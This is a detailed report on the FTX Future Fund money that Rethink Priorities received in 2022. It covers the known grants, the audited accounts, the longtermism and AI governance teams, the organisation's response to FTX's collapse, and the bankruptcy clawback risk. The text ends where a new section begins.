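# FTX money at Rethink Priorities in 2022: its longtermism and AI governance research

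## Rethink Priorities, the Future Fund and the amounts on record

Rethink Priorities (RP) is a US nonprofit research organisation in effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. It studies animal welfare, global health, long-term risks to humanity and the movement itself. In 2022 RP accepted money from the FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker funded by Sam Bankman-Fried and other executives of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and built a research team largely to work with that fund. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, with customers unable to withdraw their deposits, and the Future Fund ended the same month. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

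The amount of FTX money that reached RP is only partly known. One grant is publicly recorded as $700,000. RP announced a second without giving the amount. It also mentioned contributions from a bankrupt donor in its audited accounts, but gave no total.

### Rethink Priorities up to 2022

Peter Wildeford and Marcus Davis started RP in 2018. According to Greig (2022), *Rethink Priorities’ 2022 Impact, 2023 Strategy, and Funding Gaps*, they put in $12,500 of their own money and meant it as a six-month experiment. RP at first operated under the legal umbrella of another charity, Rethink Charity, and worked mainly on animal welfare, where its founders thought good research was scarce. It became independent in 2020, when it had 16 staff and spent about $750,000 a year. In 2021 it had 28 staff and a budget of $2.1 million. In 2022 it hired 32 people and reached 58 permanent staff.

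Much of that last jump went into work on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, partly by preventing catastrophes, is a key moral priority. RP had begun to set up an AI governance team in 2021, at the request of what Greig called key stakeholders in the movement. Its longtermism department, which included that team and a second one for other long-term projects, grew from three people at the start of 2022 to 19 by November, counting temporary fellows and contractors. Longtermism took 36% of RP's research time that year, the same share as animal welfare. Global health took 17% and surveys 10%.

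RP paid for this with money from a small number of donors. Greig wrote that RP was "often quite reliant on relatively few donors", and on a single donor for some projects. Its main client for commissioned research was Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism, now called Coefficient Giving.

### The Future Fund and its ways of giving

The Future Fund opened at the end of February 2022, in the middle of RP's expansion. It was the part of the FTX Foundation that made grants to improve humanity's long-term prospects. In its launch announcement, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion. Bankman-Fried was the foundation's main donor. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm Alameda Research, and the FTX executives Gary Wang and Nishad Singh also made major contributions. Nick Beckstead,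 who had made grants at Open Philanthropy, led a team of four that included the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism.

The team was especially keen on projects that could grow to spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It treated 2022 as a test of how to give money away on that scale, so it tried several methods at once. Anyone could apply to an open call, which ran for three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications. The fund also recruited over 100 regrantors, people outside its staff who were each given a budget of between $100,000 and a few million dollars. When a regrantor recommended a grant, the staff screened it for possible harms and conflicts of interest but approved it by default, usually within 72 hours.

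For staff-led grants, the fund's own team heard of a project, thought it a good idea and funded it. Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, counted 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in the fund's first four months. Regrantors made 168 of these, worth $31 million, and the open call accounted for 69, worth about $26 million. The staff made only 25 grants, but these were worth $73 million, an average of nearly $3 million each. By 1 September the fund put its awards at $160 million, according to Fortune (2022).

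### The $700,000 grant

The fund's public list of grants, as of July 2022, has one entry for RP, a $700,000 grant to support its "research and projects aimed at improving humanity's long-term prospects". The entry doesn't specify a grant period, a breakdown of the money or a team.

The month and route of the award are less certain than the amount. An online grant aggregator, citing an archived copy of the list, dates the grant to March 2022 and classes it as staff-led, but also marks the entry as having failed a source check. The list's wording gives the staff-led classification some support, because entries for regrants typically begin "This regrant will support", while RP's begins "We recommended a grant". However, the fund used that phrase for open-call awards as well as for its staff's own choices. If March is correct, the grant was very probably staff-led, because the open call did not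 close until 21 March and applicants were still waiting for answers in April.

The fund's own figures, from Beckstead and colleagues, break down the 25 staff-led grants by subject. Only one, of about $5 million, fell under artificial intelligence. So if RP's grant was staff-led and dates from the spring, the fund did not classify it as an AI grant. RP may still have spent the money on AI governance, because the stated purpose is broad enough to cover that and almost anything else its longtermism department did.

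RP's grant was about half of one per cent of what the Future Fund had awarded by the end of June. Most of the staff-led grants were for $500,000 or more, and RP's was well below the staff-led average.

A single entry is weak evidence that RP received only one grant. Beckstead and colleagues said the published lists covered the fund's "public grants", which implies that there were others. The lists also changed. A commenter on the launch announcement noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, was on the website on 31 August 2022 but later disappeared, and asked the fund what had happened to it.

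### A second grant, of unknown size

The Future Fund made RP at least one other award. Rethink Priorities' *Announcing EA Pulse, large monthly US surveys on EA* (September 2022) introduced a survey of the American public's attitudes to effective altruism and its causes, and credited a Future Fund grant with making the project possible. RP planned to survey several thousand people a month for a twelve-month trial. One of RP's two chief executives explained in the comments that the grant covered 0.3 of a full-time post, the running of the survey and payments to participants. RP was still seeking funding for the rest of the survey team's salaries.

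Nobody gave the amount, but it can be roughly estimated. Several thousand people a month, taken as 3,000 to 9,000, would be 36,000 to 108,000 responses over the year. At an assumed $1 to $5 per response (RP published no price), the survey would have cost $36,000 to $540,000, plus a fraction of one salary. Even the top of that range is below the $700,000 grant.

It is also unclear whether RP ever received the money. Moss and Jamie E (2023) wrote in *Re-announcing Pulse* that the Future Fund "was originally going to" support the survey, and that RP had delayed it while looking for another funder. The most natural reading is that the fund had approved a grant but not paid it. But their wording also allows that RP received part of the money and left it unspent once FTX failed.

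### The grant set against RP's accounts

Rethink Priorities' *Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report* for 2022 shows how large the $700,000 was for RP. Contributions were $11,487,954, about double the $5.6 million of 2021. Expenses were $7,734,979, nearly four times the previous year's $2.0 million. RP therefore ended 2022 with much more money than it started with, and held $10.6 million in cash.

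On these figures, the known grant was about 6% of contributions and 9% of expenses, and accounted for roughly an eighth of the increase in contributions from 2021. If the fund gave nothing else, RP could still have grown very fast that year without it.

The accounts do suggest there was other money. In a note on risks, management disclosed that RP had received contributions "directly and indirectly, from an entity that has entered bankruptcy", and that a bankruptcy court might demand the money back. The note does not name the entity, though FTX is the obvious candidate. It also gives no amount or year, so some of the gifts could date from before 2022.

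Both of the grants that can be identified came from the Future Fund itself. If those count as direct, "indirectly" implies that at least one further contribution reached RP through somebody else. A charity that the Future Fund had paid could have made its own grant to RP. Longview Philanthropy, for example, had received $15 million from the fund to give to longtermist causes, although nothing shows that any of it went to RP. RP also acts as a fiscal sponsor, receiving and administering money for projects that are not legal entities. Greig's revenue figures for RP include such projects, so a gift intended for one of them could appear in RP's books.

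Regrants are another possible source. The head of Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team, which worked on long-term projects outside AI governance, was also a regrantor for the Future Fund, separately from the RP job. This shows close ties between the two organisations but is not evidence of a payment, and none of the regrants on the July list went to RP. RP's survey team had also applied to a regranting programme run by Clearer Thinking, a group that makes tools for better decisions. RP did not say where that programme's money came from or whether the application succeeded.

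### Why 6% seems too small

RP's leaders described the money as more important than a 6% share of income would suggest. In November 2022, Wildeford, Davis and colleagues wrote in *Rethink Priorities’ Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* that in August they had rehearsed losing FTX funding, partly because of its "relative size and importance" to RP.

The 6% figure may understate the grant's importance to RP's long-term work, because it compares the grant with all of RP's income, including money that donors had given for farmed fish and insects and that RP could not move elsewhere. According to Greig, RP's spending followed its division of research time fairly closely. If so, the longtermism department cost about 36% of $7.7 million, or $2.8 million, and the grant would have covered a quarter of that. It would have covered a larger share of the costs of the General Longtermism team alone.

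| $700,000 compared with | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All contributions to RP, 2022 | $11,487,954 | 6% |
| Contributions restricted by donors to a purpose or period | $9,399,167 | 7% |
| All RP expenses, 2022 | $7,734,979 | 9% |
| Longtermism department's spending (estimate) | about $2.8 million | 25% |

The last row assumes that RP spent the whole grant on that department in 2022. If it spread the money over two years, each year's share would be about half as large.

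RP quite likely expected more money from FTX. A new funder had announced that it might spend up to $1 billion a year, had backed RP within months of opening, and was looking for the kind of very large project that RP had set up a team to study. A rehearsal for losing a donor would cover expected gifts as well as those already received. Such expectations would not appear in the accounts, because the accounting rules RP follows have it record a gift when the donor promises it unconditionally, and a conditional promise only once RP has substantially met the conditions. At the end of 2022 donors owed RP $247,048 in promised contributions, compared with $1.2 million a year earlier. So any larger sum that RP was counting on from FTX had either never become a firm promise or was no longer on the books by then.

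The remaining possibility is that the other gifts were large. At the end of 2022, RP held $2.7 million restricted to artificial intelligence and $2.0 million restricted to longtermism, and its accounts do not identify the donors. FTX money could make up a good part of those balances, but Open Philanthropy and others were also funding this kind of work, so the balances alone are weak evidence that the FTX gifts were large.

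If "large" means a fifth of RP's contributions in 2022, FTX money would have had to total about $2.3 million, which is $1.6 million more than the one published grant. Even on the generous estimate above, and even if the fund paid it in full, the survey grant would fill only about a third of that gap. The other million or so would have had to come from regrants, gifts through other charities and money for sponsored projects. RP reported its contributions as a single sum, without naming donors, so its accounts don't show whether FTX money reached that total.

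## What the money was for: large longtermist projects and AI governance

FTX mattered far more to one of the longtermism department's two teams than to the other. The General Longtermism team, which had seven people by November 2022, looked for new projects that could protect humanity's long-term future. The AI Governance and Strategy team, which had twelve, studied how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. Both counts include temporary staff. Both teams were new, and Greig dated the start of their growth to around the last quarter of 2021.

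### A team built to work with the Future Fund

Before the Future Fund opened, RP had decided what its AI team would do. In its plans for 2022, Rethink Priorities (2021) said the department's main focus would be "AI governance projects on behalf of Open Philanthropy". It had not yet chosen a direction for the rest of the department, which might continue earlier work on nuclear risks and forecasting or explore something new. RP hoped to raise $1.41 million for longtermism research by the end of 2022, and the Future Fund's $700,000 was about half of that.

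The new direction was "longtermist megaprojects", RP's term for projects with a decent chance of reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe) while spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Linch Zhang, who led the General Longtermism team, settled its strategy in about January or February 2022. Three weeks after the Future Fund opened, *Rethink Priorities’ Operations team is expanding* (abrahamrowe, 2022) listed megaproject incubation among RP's new programmes. RP planned to begin with one to three projects.

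The idea made sense at the time because many people in effective altruism thought the movement had more money than good ways to spend it. RP had said it wanted to help solve this "funding overhang". The Future Fund had the same problem on a larger scale.

Greig wrote that RP had set up the megaproject work "in large part to work with the FTX Future Fund", and that its longtermist work outside AI had been "heavily focused" on the fund. "Work with" probably meant that the team would find and test ideas, and that the fund was the most likely source of money to carry them out. If so, losing the fund would hurt the team even if somebody else paid its salaries.

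In Rethink Priorities' review of the team's first year, Zhang put the team's costs from January to November 2022 at about $721,000. Direct costs, mostly payroll, were $542,000, and the team's share of RP's operations was $179,000. The money paid for 54.5 months of full-time research work, an average of about five people, counting a fraction of the executives' time. That is roughly $13,000 per person per month.

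The total is very close to the $700,000 grant, but no public record shows that the grant paid for this team alone, or for all of its work. Zhang wrote that the team also had enough money from "non-FTX sources" to last until the end of 2023. At the 2022 rate of spending, those 13 months would cost about $850,000, and more with the seven people the team had by then.

### From a few hundred ideas to thirteen short studies

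The team's main approach was to start with the project. Staff would look for ideas that seemed good assuming an ideal founder ran them, narrow these to five to ten by studying their feasibility, and then recruit founders. They also tried starting with people, by listing strong founders and matching them to projects. A third approach was to give operational help to organisations others had already started. Rethink Priorities also considered a formal "Longtermist Incubator" and invited applications from people who might lead it.

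The staff collected a few hundred ideas by going through existing lists, talking to experts and adding some of their own. They then removed duplicates and any ideas that were vague, clearly low in impact or hard to scale, which left just over 100.

Next they ranked these with a weighted-factor model. In such a model, the scorer rates each idea on several factors, multiplies each rating by a weight for the importance of that factor, and adds up the results. The team used five factors:

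- impact at scale
- tractability, meaning how feasible it is to make progress
- downside risk
- cost
- the team's comparative advantage, meaning how well suited it was to the work

Two team members quickly did most of the scoring. Zhang did not give the weights. The method takes little effort, but adding up ratings has a known weakness. A very high impact score can offset a very low feasibility score, so an idea that nobody could carry out may still rank well.

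The scores were meant only to help the team choose ideas for further research. It chose ideas that scored highly, that different people had scored very differently, or that seemed interesting for some other reason. Disagreement is a sensible criterion because more research is most likely to change an idea's ranking when people disagree about its merits.

The next step was a "speedrun", about ten hours of focused work on one idea. The team planned to write 20 before reviewing the approach and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed. Some of the 13 covered internal questions, such as which causes to focus on, rather than particular projects.

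Zhang called this description a "clean retelling" of a messier process. The model was hard to do well. Zhang began it, two colleagues continued it, and a research assistant who joined in August took over much of the work. By the end of the year it was nearly useful to people outside RP, but there was much less money for megaprojects.

### What the team spent its time on

The speedruns took up very little of the team's time. Thirteen studies of ten hours each come to 130 hours, less than one of the 54.5 months of full-time work that RP paid for. Even if discussion and editing tripled that, the speedruns would account for under 5% of the total.

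Much more went into programmes for finding and advising people. Renan Araujo, a researcher on the team, spent most of his time on Condor Camp, which introduces talented Brazilian students to longtermism. Its pilot in mid-2022 brought 13 university students to Cusco, Peru, for what RP described as a ten-day workshop. Greig reported that at least seven of them had done something related within three months, such as founding Brazil's first university group for effective altruism. It is hard to know how much the camp contributed, because RP had picked students with strong records, including medals in international science olympiads, and had no comparison group.

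Ben Snodin, a senior researcher, co-founded EA Pathfinder, which helps mid-career professionals move into work that does more good. He spent most of his time on it from April to September, when he stepped back for personal reasons. By the end of the year it had served or was serving 110 people with career advice, coaching, mentoring and introductions to employers. For much of 2022 the two programmes occupied two of the team's few permanent researchers, though neither was close to being a megaproject.

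The deeper studies mostly began in the second half of the year, after the team had hired more people. Jam Kraprayoon studied the mass use of air sterilisation, particularly ultraviolet-C light, to stop diseases from spreading indoors, and found the case for it reasonably convincing. He and 1Day Sooner, a pandemic preparedness charity, released a report on indoor air quality with recommendations for funders and sent comments to the US Environmental Protection Agency. He also ran surveys on what Americans thought of the technology. This was probably the team's most complete project research, since it went from an idea to advice that a funder could use.

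Other studies did not get as far. In April, Max Räuker examined how people enter AI safety research and came up with two recruitment schemes that seemed possible to pilot. He then moved to AI governance, and nobody took over the schemes. Marie Buhl studied ways to support independent researchers, such as fellowships or an organisation that would give them an institutional home. She thought the area was promising and was still working on it at the end of the year.

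Finding founders was harder than finding ideas. Zhang had long been interested in civilisational shelters, refuges that could help some people survive a global catastrophe, and spent part of the year looking for somebody to build them. On Zhang's recommendation, two people received grants to explore this work, and one of them helped organise a weekend meeting about shelters. But Zhang did not find a team suited to lead the full project, and wrote that there had been "noticeably less progress" than expected. Zhang also came to think building shelters was no longer worth the cost, partly because advanced AI might arrive fairly soon and partly because less money was available.

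The search went better for an early-warning forecasting centre, which would try to detect dangerous turning points in advance. Zhang published the idea in March, and a reader with experience in epidemic intelligence responded. They met weekly to plan an organisation provisionally named Farpoint, which was still looking for funding at the end of the year.

The team had therefore moved away from megaprojects before FTX collapsed. Zhang explained that small projects that looked cost-effective were much easier to find than large ones, that some team members preferred small projects, and that people outside the team had criticised the "megaproject" label. Greig also wrote that the best projects found so far needed millions of dollars rather than hundreds of millions. This is some evidence against the assumption behind the team, that large amounts of longtermist money were waiting for large projects,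 but it is weak because the team did few studies and most were short.

### Zhang's work as a regrantor

Zhang also recommended 16 grants to ten individuals and groups as a regrantor for FTX's Future Fund. At the same time, Zhang was a guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate effective altruist grantmaker. The Future Fund had asked regrantors not to reveal their role, so Zhang disclosed it only after FTX collapsed. In Rethink Priorities' review, Zhang wrote that the grantmaking was "not officially a part of my RP work". But RP's research helped Zhang judge grants, and questions that came up in grantmaking helped the team choose research topics.

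One of the two shelter grants probably came from the Future Fund. Its July list includes a $32,000 regrant to an architecture student interested in building shelters, which matches Zhang's description of one recipient. The student was outside RP and received the money for a master's degree.

No public document shows that a regrant, from Zhang or anybody else, reached one of RP's own projects. Condor Camp, EA Pathfinder and Farpoint are not among the regrants on the July list, but it includes only about a quarter of the regrants made by the end of June, so a project's absence proves little. RP did not name the donors behind the two programmes in 2022. Greig wrote that Condor Camp had secured funding for the following year, but Zhang described it as still seeking money. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* grant page lists a grant of $301,197 in June 2023.

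### How far the money reached AI governance

The AI Governance and Strategy team did a wide range of work in 2022, much of it unpublished. In September it held a retreat on long-term AI strategy for about 35 researchers and practitioners. It was also building a database of AI policies that the US government could adopt, and surveying experts on what AI governance should aim for in the medium term. Other projects covered:

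- international agreements on AI safety that would include both the US and China
- ways to monitor or restrict the possession and use of AI chips
- rewards for people who report safety problems in AI systems
- how quickly AI technologies spread, and by what routes

With RP's Special Projects team, which gave administrative support to new organisations, it also advised Epoch, a group that forecasts AI development.

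The Future Fund's grant had a broad purpose, so it could have paid for any of this work. If it paid for the General Longtermism team, a little of it almost certainly went to work on AI. Besides Räuker's recruitment study, that team briefly investigated whether to set up organisations for AI auditing (independent checks on AI systems) and for alignment prizes (awards for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). If each investigation took ten hours, like the speedruns, it cost RP roughly $800 at the team's average rate.

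The AI governance team had another major funder, Open Philanthropy. It first gave RP a $612,185 contract for AI governance research, which it expected to inform its own grants in AI policy. It then recommended $2,728,319 over two years to expand the work. This second award almost certainly dates from March 2022, because it followed support given in July 2021, and a later grant of $154,801 for research on security features in AI hardware followed what Open Philanthropy called its "March 2022 support".

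The AI governance team probably cost about $2 million in 2022. That is the whole department's estimated spending of $2.8 million minus the General Longtermism team's costs, scaled up to a full year. Half of the two-year grant would pay for two thirds of the $2 million. The earlier contract could have covered most of the rest, though RP had probably spent some of it in 2021.

Open Philanthropy was probably not the only source of AI money, however. Its two awards total $3.3 million, but RP spent an estimated $2.0 million on AI governance in 2022 and still held $2.7 million restricted to AI at the end of the year, for a total of $4.7 million. Some of the difference may have been money for Epoch, one of the projects RP sponsored. The rest could have come from any donor, including one linked to FTX.

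Wildeford and colleagues named three teams whose strategies relied partly on FTX funding for RP and others in the movement: General Longtermism, Special Projects and Surveys. RP's leaders did not describe the AI governance team as dependent on FTX. Greig credited Open Philanthropy, among others, with trusting RP to launch that team and other new ones.

FTX money could still have helped the AI team indirectly, by paying for other longtermist work and so freeing unrestricted donations for RP to spend on AI. Greig wrote that the longtermism department "has not been notably constrained by funding" in 2022, so this effect was probably small. RP could probably have paid for its AI governance research without the Future Fund's grant.

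## November 2022: what Rethink Priorities said and what it changed

The Future Fund's staff resigned on Thursday 10 November 2022 over possible "deception or dishonesty" at FTX (Reynolds 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next morning, and Bankman-Fried resigned as its chief executive (Morris 2022, *FTX files Chapter 11 bankruptcy, Sam Bankman-Fried resigns as CEO*). This left RP's General Longtermism team without the funder it existed largely to work with.

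### The leadership statement

RP's executives and board, including Wildeford, published a joint statement on 23 November. They condemned "any potential fraud or misuse of customer funds" at FTX "unequivocally and in the strongest possible terms". They described RP's own financial and legal position as stable and did not plan to lay off staff or cut salaries. But they said RP would find it harder to keep growing and would have to fill a funding gap over the coming years.

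RP mostly paused further hiring for General Longtermism, Special Projects and Surveys, the three teams whose strategies had relied partly on FTX money. It also began to rethink those strategies. AI Governance and Strategy, whose main known funder was Open Philanthropy, was not one of these teams.

The Surveys team had been counting on a Future Fund grant for its monthly poll of Americans. Special Projects was exposed mainly through the new groups it supported, which were supposed to raise their own money and pay for its help out of their budgets. Those groups would find it harder to raise money with the Future Fund gone. RP still went ahead with a Special Projects hiring round that had started before the collapse, because it needed people to assess and take on new groups.

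The pause also delayed some longtermism research roles that RP had not yet advertised. Wildeford told a reader that RP had planned to open them in December and now expected to do so later in 2023. Wildeford did not say which team the roles were for, so the AI governance team may also have had to wait for new staff. RP still seems to have intended to make these hires, since the budget it published two days after the statement allowed for about three more people in the longtermism department.

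### How RP had prepared

RP had taken two precautions against losing FTX money. One was to forecast its income on the assumption that pledged or likely donations from cryptocurrency donors were less reliable than other donations. RP did not say how much it discounted them. If it had counted a $1 million pledge at half its value, for example, losing the pledge would have left its income $500,000 below forecast instead of $1 million below.

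RP adopted this rule because cryptocurrency prices are volatile. The rule works well enough when a donor becomes poorer, but it gives no protection if a bankruptcy court orders RP to return money it has already received. RP was taking legal advice on that risk.

The second precaution was a crisis-management exercise in August 2022, in which RP simulated losing access to FTX funds. RP held such exercises regularly, and Wildeford and colleagues said they chose this scenario because the funding was important to RP and cryptocurrency projects often fail. They denied having any non-public information about FTX or Bankman-Fried. This is easy to believe, as several large cryptocurrency firms had collapsed earlier that summer and anyone reading the news could have thought of the same scenario.

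It is harder to tell whether the rehearsal changed anything. RP did not publish what it learned, and a reader who asked for a write-up in January 2023 got no answer in the comments. The General Longtermism team kept growing. According to Rethink Priorities, three research fellows joined it in September, a month after the exercise, but they were on temporary contracts and RP may have hired them before August. The team also had enough money from other donors to last until the end of 2023, which would have been a sensible goal in planning for the loss of FTX's funding. But RP could have been in that position without any rehearsal, because donors had been giving generously to longtermist work.

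RP's leaders thought in hindsight that they could have done more to share their risk assessments with the rest of the effective altruism movement. They were also reconsidering how RP managed risk and vetted donors, but did not believe any change they made "would have caught this specific issue".

I think sharing the assessments would not have exposed a fraud, but it might have led other grant recipients to keep larger reserves or wait before making commitments.

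Individuals were the most vulnerable. Zhang, who had recommended 16 Future Fund grants, wrote that they had caused "some large work/life changes" for recipients and that the grants' moral and legal status was now very uncertain. Zhang tried to contact all the recipients and offer help.

### The dispute over the wording

The condemnation drew more argument than anything else in the statement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected in the comments that "any potential fraud" would include minor offences and ones committed for good reasons. Nobody at RP yet knew exactly what had happened at FTX, and Habryka doubted that RP's leaders really believed something so sweeping. Zhang replied that the statement condemned only fraud at FTX, and that its useful parts were about RP's finances and plans. But Zhang had read a draft, had thought that "strongest possible terms" didn't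 really make sense, and regretted not saying so.

Another commenter, Jason, defended the wording as suited to a public statement. He argued that journalists would quote a sentence or two, so each sentence had to stand alone, and that milder language would have understated how RP felt. His argument explains the strong tone better than the breadth of the wording. Habryka's suggestion, to strongly condemn the misuse of customers' funds and trust at FTX, was narrower and just as easy to quote. However, it would have stated as fact what was still an allegation, and RP's leaders may have written "potential" to avoid doing so.

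### How large the funding gaps were

On 25 November Greig published RP's annual appeal for donations, with an estimate of how much more money each department needed. Without growing, the longtermism department needed $0.7 million by the end of 2022 and $3.4 million by the end of 2023.

Both figures are shortfalls against a reserve target, not ordinary deficits. RP wanted each department to end the year with enough money to run for another 18 months. Greig also left out all future income, even grants that RP thought it would probably receive. The gap for 2023 is much larger because it assumes a year of spending with no new donations.

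The two gaps can be combined to estimate the department's costs and savings. Let C be its costs for a year and R the money it would hold at the end of 2022. The target is 1.5 × C, so:

- the gap at the end of 2022 is 1.5C − R = $0.7 million
- the gap at the end of 2023 is 1.5C − (R − C) = $3.4 million

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives C = $2.7 million, which makes R about $3.35 million. So the department could have run for about 15 months, until around March 2024, without new funding. The costs used here already include a 15% increase, mainly for inflation, and about three planned hires.

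Greig calculated the $0.7 million gap from costs and reserves. It happens to match the Future Fund's $700,000 grant, but it does not measure what RP lost when FTX failed. The gap would have existed even if the fund had survived, unless RP had received more money.

The same calculation for RP's other established research departments gives very different results:

| Department | Gap, end of 2022 | Gap, end of 2023 | Implied yearly costs | Implied reserves |
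|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermism | $0.7M | $3.4M | $2.7M | 15 months |
| Animal welfare | $1.4M | $3.7M | $2.3M | 11 months |
| Global health | $1.8M | $3.2M | $1.4M | 3 months |
| Surveys and movement research | $1.2M | $2.1M | $0.9M | 2 months |

Greig rounded the gaps, so the reserve figures for the two smaller departments could be off by a couple of months. Longtermism was still clearly in the best position. Greig explained that RP had collected more restricted grants for it than for other areas, and that a lack of money had not noticeably held the department back in 2022.

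The department may have been even better funded. RP's audited accounts show $4.7 million restricted to AI and longtermism at the end of 2022, compared with the $3.35 million implied by the appeal. Some of this was probably for sponsored projects such as Epoch, which Greig excluded. But if most of it was for RP's own teams, the department was already close to its 18-month target of about $4 million.

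The surveys team was much more vulnerable. It was one of the three teams that had relied on FTX, and its department had almost no reserves. The calculation ignores the team's income from running surveys for other organisations, which included more than 15 substantial commissions in the previous year. But Greig wrote that the team was turning down some large commissions because it had too few staff and lacked the restricted funding even to stay at its current size. Global health also had small reserves, but a single funder had been paying all its costs and was discussing a renewal.

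In the longtermism department, the main damage was to plans for growth. If RP grew by about 25% in 2023, the department's funding gap at the end of the year would rise from $3.4 million to $5.8 million. If RP somewhat more than doubled in size over two years, the gap would be $8.6 million. The Future Fund had been an obvious source of that money. Greig wrote that RP's reserves kept it from feeling "existentially threatened", but that some of its most promising new projects would have to wait for new funders.

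RP kept growing, but more slowly. In its summary of 2023, Rethink Priorities (2023) expected to have made 14 new hires, compared with 32 in 2022, and to end the year with 72 permanent staff. That 24% increase almost exactly matched the moderate growth Greig had described. Raising money had become harder, and RP based its funding targets on 12 months of reserves instead of 18.

Spending on both longtermism teams seems to have risen, though the General Longtermism team got smaller. It had seven people in late 2022, three of them temporary, and four by mid-2023, not counting Zhang, who by then worked separately. In 2023, RP spent 23% of its $11.4 million on AI, or about $2.6 million, compared with an estimated $2.0 million in 2022. It spent another 10%, or about $1.1 million, on the former General Longtermism team's work, compared with an estimated $0.8 million in 2022.

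### From megaprojects to small AI projects

The General Longtermism team spent the winter deciding what to do next. Zhang guessed that the money available to effective altruism had fallen by about three quarters since the start of 2022, because of FTX and a drop in technology shares. As a result, the movement could afford few projects costing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Zhang thought the team's two main options were to keep looking for new projects to launch or to join the AI governance team and study how to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe.

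The team chose to keep launching projects, but smaller ones. In the team's 2023 strategy, Rethink Priorities (2023) attributed the end of the megaproject work to "the changes in the post-FTX funding landscape". This was only part of the reason, because the team had been gradually moving towards smaller projects before FTX collapsed. RP renamed the team Existential Security. Ben Snodin took over as leader, and Zhang, who had never really wanted to be a manager, moved to independent research within RP.

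The team planned to spend 65% of its time on new projects. It wanted to write five detailed proposals by the end of June, find founders for them and launch one project by the end of October. It planned to spend most of its remaining time researching the effective altruism movement's strategy. In June 2023 it dropped that research and limited itself to AI projects, because most of its best ideas were about AI and growing public concern about AI had made some of those ideas look more feasible. So the loss of FTX money helps explain why the team gave up on very large projects, but not why it turned to AI.

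Snodin later wrote that the team started with about 300 ideas, seriously considered 19 and looked for founders for four. By December it was about to launch one, a project to prepare university students for careers in US AI policy, with roughly $65,000 in starting money. It had also been running an AI advocacy project itself since June. The incubation work took about two and a half years of full-time labour. At the team's 2022 rate of about $13,000 per person per month, that would have cost around $400,000.

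Despite this progress, the team decided to stop looking for outside founders by default. Snodin gave three main reasons:

- Money was scarcer than expected, even allowing for the changes since mid-2022, and funders were sceptical of incubators.
- AI projects needed founders who knew the field well, which ruled out many experienced entrepreneurs.
- There were fewer strong candidates than the team had hoped.

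The shortage of money also weakened the case for incubation. A new organisation adds to the total amount of work when funders have plenty to give, but may mostly compete with existing organisations for the same grants when they don't. FTX's collapse had removed one large source of longtermist money, so it probably contributed to the team's difficulties a year later, but Snodin did not separate its effect from other changes in funding.

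### The AI governance team becomes an institute

The AI Governance and Strategy team had an easier year. In 2023 RP turned it into the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* listed three teams, working on AI regulation, on the chips and computing power behind AI, and on international governance and China. RP's researchers had already been studying all three subjects in 2022.

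Open Philanthropy remained a major funder. In January 2024 it recommended a grant of $2,916,898 for the institute's salaries and other running costs, and in April it added $828,049 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). The two grants totaled more than five times the Future Fund's published grant to RP. The institute was still legally part of RP, which handled its operations and whose board oversaw it.

RP later stopped listing staff under either existential security or AI governance. Asked about this, RP said that former members of both teams were working "under a new banner" through its special projects programme. At least one person from the old General Longtermism team, Renan Araujo, went to IAPS, and *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron* announced his promotion to director of programs there. Wildeford stepped down as RP's co-chief executive to concentrate on AI and became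 the institute's chief strategy officer. In November 2025, *Rethink Priorities* (Davis, kierangreig and colleagues, 2025) described the institute's separation from RP as "upcoming". Its budget had no existential security department but included a new AI Strategy team, which had cost about $25,000 in 2025 and could use up to $525,000 more by the end of 2026.

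## Returning or reserving the money: the legal risk and the public record

FTX's collapse also put at risk the money RP had already received. US bankruptcy law lets a failed company's estate take back, or "claw back", some payments the company made before it failed, including gifts to charities that knew of no wrongdoing. The estate had until November 2024 to sue over RP's $700,000 grant and any other gifts in the undisclosed total.

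### How an estate can recover a donation

Under section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code, an estate can cancel certain payments that the bankrupt company made in the two years before it filed. FTX filed on 11 November 2022, so this period began on 11 November 2020 and includes a gift made in March 2022.

The estate must also show either that the company made the payment with actual intent to cheat creditors or that the payment was constructively fraudulent. Constructive fraud requires no bad intent, only that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" in return and was insolvent at the time or became insolvent by paying. This is easier to argue against a charity, because donors usually get little back. The estate was also ready to argue that FTX had been insolvent for long enough to meet the second condition. *Not just one bad apple*, by the newsletter writer Molly White,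 described a suit against the rival exchange Binance in which the estate claimed that FTX was insolvent by early 2021 at the latest.

A recipient can defend itself by showing both that it took the money in good faith and that it gave the bankrupt company value in exchange. Nothing suggests that RP acted in bad faith, but it would have had trouble showing that it gave value. The statute defines value as property or the settling of a debt, and the Future Fund's grant supported research meant to benefit humanity in general. RP's own accounts don't help either, because they record the bankrupt donor's money under "contributions" rather than "program fees", which clients pay for research.

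Congress gave charities some protection in 1998. A bankruptcy estate cannot use a constructive fraud claim to recover a charitable gift of up to 15% of the donor's gross annual income, or a larger one that fits the donor's usual giving. But this covers only gifts from "a natural person", so it would not protect a charity that received a grant from a company or a foundation.

State law can extend the look-back period. Section 544 of the U.S. Code allows an estate to cancel any payment that an ordinary creditor could have cancelled under state law. Creditors generally have four years in Delaware, where the FTX case was heard, according to FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 6. Commerce and Trade § 1309*. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, the basic period is the same in California, where RP is incorporated, with an outer limit of seven years. The longer period makes no difference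 to a gift from March 2022, but it could matter for earlier gifts, since four years before the bankruptcy reaches back to November 2018, and RP was founded that year.

### Money that came through somebody else

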